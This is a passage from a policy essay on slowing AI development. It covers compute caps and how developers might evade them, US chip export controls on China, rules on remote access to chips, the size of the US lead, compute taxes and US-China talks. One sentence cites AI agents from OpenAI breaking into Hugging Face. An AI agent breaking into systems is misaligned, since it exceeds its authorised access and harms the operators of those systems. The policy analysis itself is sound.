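A one-year pause would therefore delay distant capabilities by less than a year, probably a few months. It would work better against a near danger. If a capability needs four times today's effective compute, developers would normally reach it in about six months. The pause would delay it until month 12 even in the first row, but it may then arrive with little warning and alongside other new abilities.

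A gradual release prevents the jump. Suppose developers could make a fifteenfold leap in effective compute when the pause ends, but the law lets it grow from its pre-pause level by no more than fifteenfold a year. They stay a year behind where they would have been without the pause for as long as the limit lasts. If the law allows thirtyfold growth, they catch up in just under four years, though progress is faster than it was before the pause. Officials can only limit physical compute, so they would have to lower the limit to account for better methods. After a year in which methods improved threefold, the first permitted runs would have to be a third as large as the largest runs before the pause, which developers would find hard to accept.

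Gradual release also leaves part of the overhang in place, and felipecalerof expects this to make the limit harder to enforce each year. With methods improving threefold a year, a forbidden model that costs $100 million to train today would cost less than $4 million after three years, even if chips became no cheaper. More companies and governments could then afford to break the rule, and a leading developer that broke it would gain a larger advantage. A limit that rises steadily reduces both problems, because the models it still forbids stay expensive and a developer that breaks it gains less.

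## Evasion and movement of development abroad

The delays calculated so far assume that developers comply. Suppose a cap allows a developer 50 of the 100 units of compute it would otherwise have used, but it secretly uses another 20. At the old pace of progress, the delay falls from 3.1 months to 1.6, so hiding a fifth of its usual compute cancels about half of the delay. The developer also gains an advantage over any rival that reports honestly.

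### Evasion within one country

To stay below a threshold, a developer might report each stage of training separately, or rent computing power from several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole run. The European Union already counts cumulative training compute across stages towards its threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning in the total for its own threshold. Officials could check the totals against cloud bills, logs of the jobs run on each chip, and records of which earlier model a new one started from. For now they mostly rely on the developer's own count. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

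It is harder to detect a developer that reports research as customer service. Training a large model used to require thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for months, while serving customers consists of many small, separate jobs, so an inspector could distinguish the two fairly well by the traffic between chips. Reasoning models have made this test less reliable. To train one, a developer has the model attempt a problem many times and then adjusts it towards the successful attempts. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks a lot like answering customers.

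Customers' invoices are better evidence. Sastry and colleagues also propose workload monitoring that would show what kind of job a data centre is running without exposing private data. They wrote in 2024 that some tools for governing compute were in trials while others still needed fundamental research. No government appears to require workload monitoring. Anthropic has agreed to admit outside evaluators, who could examine its internal records, but no law requires it to admit them.

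Developers can also move work to a stage that the rule does not measure. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together use their compute. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, took 67% in early 2024 and is projected to take 7% by late 2026. Post-training, which follows and includes work on reasoning, rose from about 5% to a projected 55%. The companies made this change because it gave better models, but a tax written in 2024 to cover only pretraining would still miss a projected 93% of their compute by late 2026.

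A charge on all compute, with refunds for proven customer use, would avoid the problem, but officials would have to know how many chips each company has. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of who owns each AI chip, but nothing like it exists yet. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Electricity meters and satellite images can reveal a large undeclared data centre, but not who is using it or for what.

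Chip designers can avoid a rule by changing the product. The American export controls of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers by keeping the computing speed and slowing the data exchange. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, calls the limits a specification error and says these chips made DeepSeek's rise possible. A year after the first controls, the government dropped the data-exchange limit and counted total processing performance instead. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which was slower at training but good at running models. Heim notes that officials took months to act after evidence that such chips also helped with reasoning.

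Officials could anticipate all of these chips because manufacturers publish specifications, but the law changed more slowly than the products. One solution is to presume that the rule covers every chip made with the most advanced methods until its maker shows otherwise. The United States already applies such a presumption to foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the government narrowed the ways around this presumption in November.

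### Export controls as a test

A participant in the 2022 thread warned that chip designers would sell to countries without a GPU tax and gain a large advantage. The participant gave the example of Bitmain, a Chinese maker of cryptocurrency-mining chips that had moved into AI. No government has tried such a tax. The closest experiment is the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China, which has run for four years.

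Chinese executives say the controls hurt their companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* cites Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on chips and had never been money. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

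The formula for a single cut implies that a developer with a sixteenth of the compute should be about 12 months behind at the old pace. IFP gets 13 months from the historical relation between compute and capabilities. But Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months on average. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, and estimates that it recovers 6.5 months. ChinaTalk adds that developers who are behind have other advantages, such as copying methods that Americans have already proved and buying training data months later at a fraction of the price.

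The controls caused only part of the gap in compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also mentions a shortage of capital, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of that of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to the controls, but if they account for a factor of four and money for the rest, the controls would have delayed Chinese developers by about six months, before accounting for any distillation.

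In 2025 Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, but according to 80,000 Hours they were still about six months behind almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough. His explanation for the narrow gap is that a country short of chips can concentrate them on one excellent model, but will struggle to run many experiments or serve many customers. Controls on chips may therefore delay the use of AI across China's economy more than they delay its best model.

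The largest known leak came through a foundry. Heim reports that TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. The dies gave China roughly the computing power of a million H100s, while even the highest estimates of smuggling at the time were tens of thousands of chips. If a million H100s could work together, they would complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about a month. News reports identified the intermediary as Sophgo, a company linked to Bitmain. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

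China's own chips still lag behind Nvidia's. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's latest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Feith supports export controls and credits them with much of this gap, but his comparison rests on published specifications and company plans.

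The 2022 objection was therefore right that buyers would turn to domestic designers. Those designers gained less than predicted because the United States and its allies also withheld advanced chipmaking equipment and, when the rules worked, TSMC's services. A tax on American purchases would restrict neither, so a foreign company could design an accelerator, have TSMC make it and use it untaxed. That would make a tax alone easier to escape than the export controls have been.

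### Exports in late 2026

US policy on chip sales to China has been inconsistent. Trump has kept controls on the best chips but has been open to selling the older H200, which Beijing has avoided in order to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In November he suggested that the United States might allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

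Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an IFP estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A former OpenAI researcher claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they cannot legally import.

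A new American rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under it, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Those chips would take 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and more than a century to perform 10^27.

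A company could try to rent slightly less than the limit at each of many data centres. The export rule counts data centres together if they share work, so using several for one large training run should exceed the limit, but running separate experiments in them might not. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the rule also covers a customer who trains models on behalf of a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. A domestic tax could use the same presumption against companies that withhold records.

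If the rule removed a full quarter of China's compute, it would delay Chinese developers by about five or six weeks at the old pace. It may remove less, because a court might decide that the Commerce Department lacks authority over renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that such rentals were not subject to export controls, and had supported a bill to gain authority over them.

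### How much delay one country can afford

A rule in one country delays dangerous AI only until developers elsewhere reach the same capability. If a US rule delays American developers by 12 months and Chinese developers are seven months behind, the first dangerous model arrives only seven months later. For the other five months, Americans go without the model's benefits while the Chinese government, which they cannot inspect, has the model.

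Amodei accordingly treats the American lead as the limit on how far democracies can slow down on their own. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months. Epoch AI's average is seven months, to which ChinaTalk adds two because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag by only about four months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this estimate is hard to reconcile with the seven-month figure, which is an average over time. With a four-month lag, a restriction confined to closed American models would keep a capability from the public for only roughly that long.

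Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. The table compares two cases. In the first, China keeps its present pace and is seven months behind the path American developers would have taken. In the second, it has to do all the work itself and is 13 months behind that path. The delays are calculated using the old pace of progress, without the effect of research compute on methods.

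| Rule in the United States alone | American delay | Who leads if China is 7 months behind | Who leads if China is 13 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the compute | 3 months | US by 4 months | US by 10 months |
| A tenth of the compute | 10 months | China by 3 months | US by 3 months |
| No progress at all for a year | 12 months | China by 5 months | US by 1 month |
| Compute grows 2x a year instead of 5x, up to a thousandfold gain | 16 months | China by 9 months | China by 3 months |

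ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, so the United States could regulate without waiting for China. Chinese developers can copy an American model only after it exists, and to overtake they would have to make the next discoveries with far fewer chips. This argument is good for a rule that delays American development by a few months. The argument for a one-year delay depends on the compute gap staying as wide as it is now and on the 13-month estimate, which is based on little evidence about distillation.

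If American companies waited six months longer to release finished models, Chinese developers would have older models to copy. If distillation is worth six months to those developers, the gap between the two countries might hardly change. American capabilities would keep growing inside the laboratories, however, so this would delay only deployment.

Companies are already trying to prevent copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts this will be enough, because resellers offer access through other countries and a model's code and actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. If the safeguards worked, they would give the United States more room to slow down.

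The United States may not slow AI development even if it gains a larger lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could regulate the pace of AI, and nobody had a clear answer. If every lead seems too small, the need to get ahead first becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

### Whether a rule slows the most careful developers first

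Scott Alexander's objection that a slowdown mostly restrains the United States and careful companies applies most clearly to voluntary restraint. When Anthropic postpones a training run, its competitors do not have to. A national law would also bind careless American companies, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that serious failures happen in the leading country too. But if the law relies on what companies report about themselves, a similar objection applies, because the law would burden honest companies more than those that hide research.

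The usual reply to the concern that development will move abroad is that the leading country controls most of the chips, so it can slow foreign developers by withholding chips, whether or not those developers care about safety. Experience with export controls partly supports this, since Chinese developers have far less compute than they want. But this cannot make a developer test its models or protect them from theft, and a company trying to catch up with few resources might spend less on both.

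Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that a short lead is a reason to keep safety rules. If rivals copy an advance within months, a country that drops its rules to move faster gives up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. That figure exaggerates the change, because test scores bunch together as the best models approach full marks, and the gap measured in months has closed much less. His main argument still holds, but it is stronger for safety rules that impose little burden than for a long delay, which could eliminate the lead.

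### Taxes that follow the customer

A government can collect a tax on AI use where the customer is, so that companies can't escape it by running their models in a country without the tax. The European Union already collects value-added tax on digital services this way, with foreign sellers charging the rate of the consumer's country. *Token Taxes* proposes the same for AI, with a surcharge at the point of sale. Officials would start by checking token counts from outside the company and could proceed to audits inside it. The tax would work reasonably well for raising revenue or slowing the replacement of workers, but it would not reach a laboratory abroad that does research and sells nothing.

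A border charge could cover some of that research. Since January 2026 the European Union has made importers of steel, cement and several other goods liable for the carbon emitted in producing them, so that foreign factories do not gain from weaker climate rules. A country that taxed research compute could similarly charge foreign developers for the compute behind any model they sold there. Officials would have to estimate the compute without access to a developer's records, and could apply a high default charge if the developer refused to provide them. The charge would put little pressure on Chinese developers, who earn much less than American ones and give away most of their best models.

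Governments could also agree on a minimum tax rate. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on profits wherever they operate. If a subsidiary pays 5%, another participating country may collect the remaining ten percentage points, which removes most of the reason to move profits. Similarly, with a minimum tax of 300% on research compute, a developer that moved its experiments to a country charging 50% would owe the other 250 points at home. Such agreements can weaken, however. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main provisions of the profit tax, and most of the leading AI developers are American.

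### Taxing chips at the source

Applying the tax or cap where the chips are made best answers the 2022 objection. If TSMC and the few other advanced foundries owed the tax on every AI chip, whoever ordered it, buyers could not avoid it by moving abroad. The United States would need the cooperation of at least Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the lithography machines. Those governments might ask for a share of the revenue.

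Such a tax would give China even more reason to build a separate supply chain. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling as a risk of governing AI through compute. Based on current figures, China would need years to catch up in chips, so the tax could support a delay of several years better than one lasting decades.

China can also retaliate. It restricted exports of rare earth metals, which are used in missiles and many electronic products, until a truce in 2025. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centres depend on many Chinese components too. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

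### Agreement with China

If China accepted the same limit, the length of the American lead would matter much less. Each government would have to verify that the other was complying, and arms control gives some reason to think they could. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what left it. Inspectors could count chips in a declared data centre in much the same way. To enforce a limit on research compute, they would also have to know what the chips were doing, which both governments would regard as highly sensitive.

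Talks between the United States and China have so far fallen well short of this. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

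Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety but gives no terms. The Straits Times describes a pledge to cooperate more but no major breakthrough. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, compute or the pace of development.

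The incident channel could still help with a later agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful. He thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.
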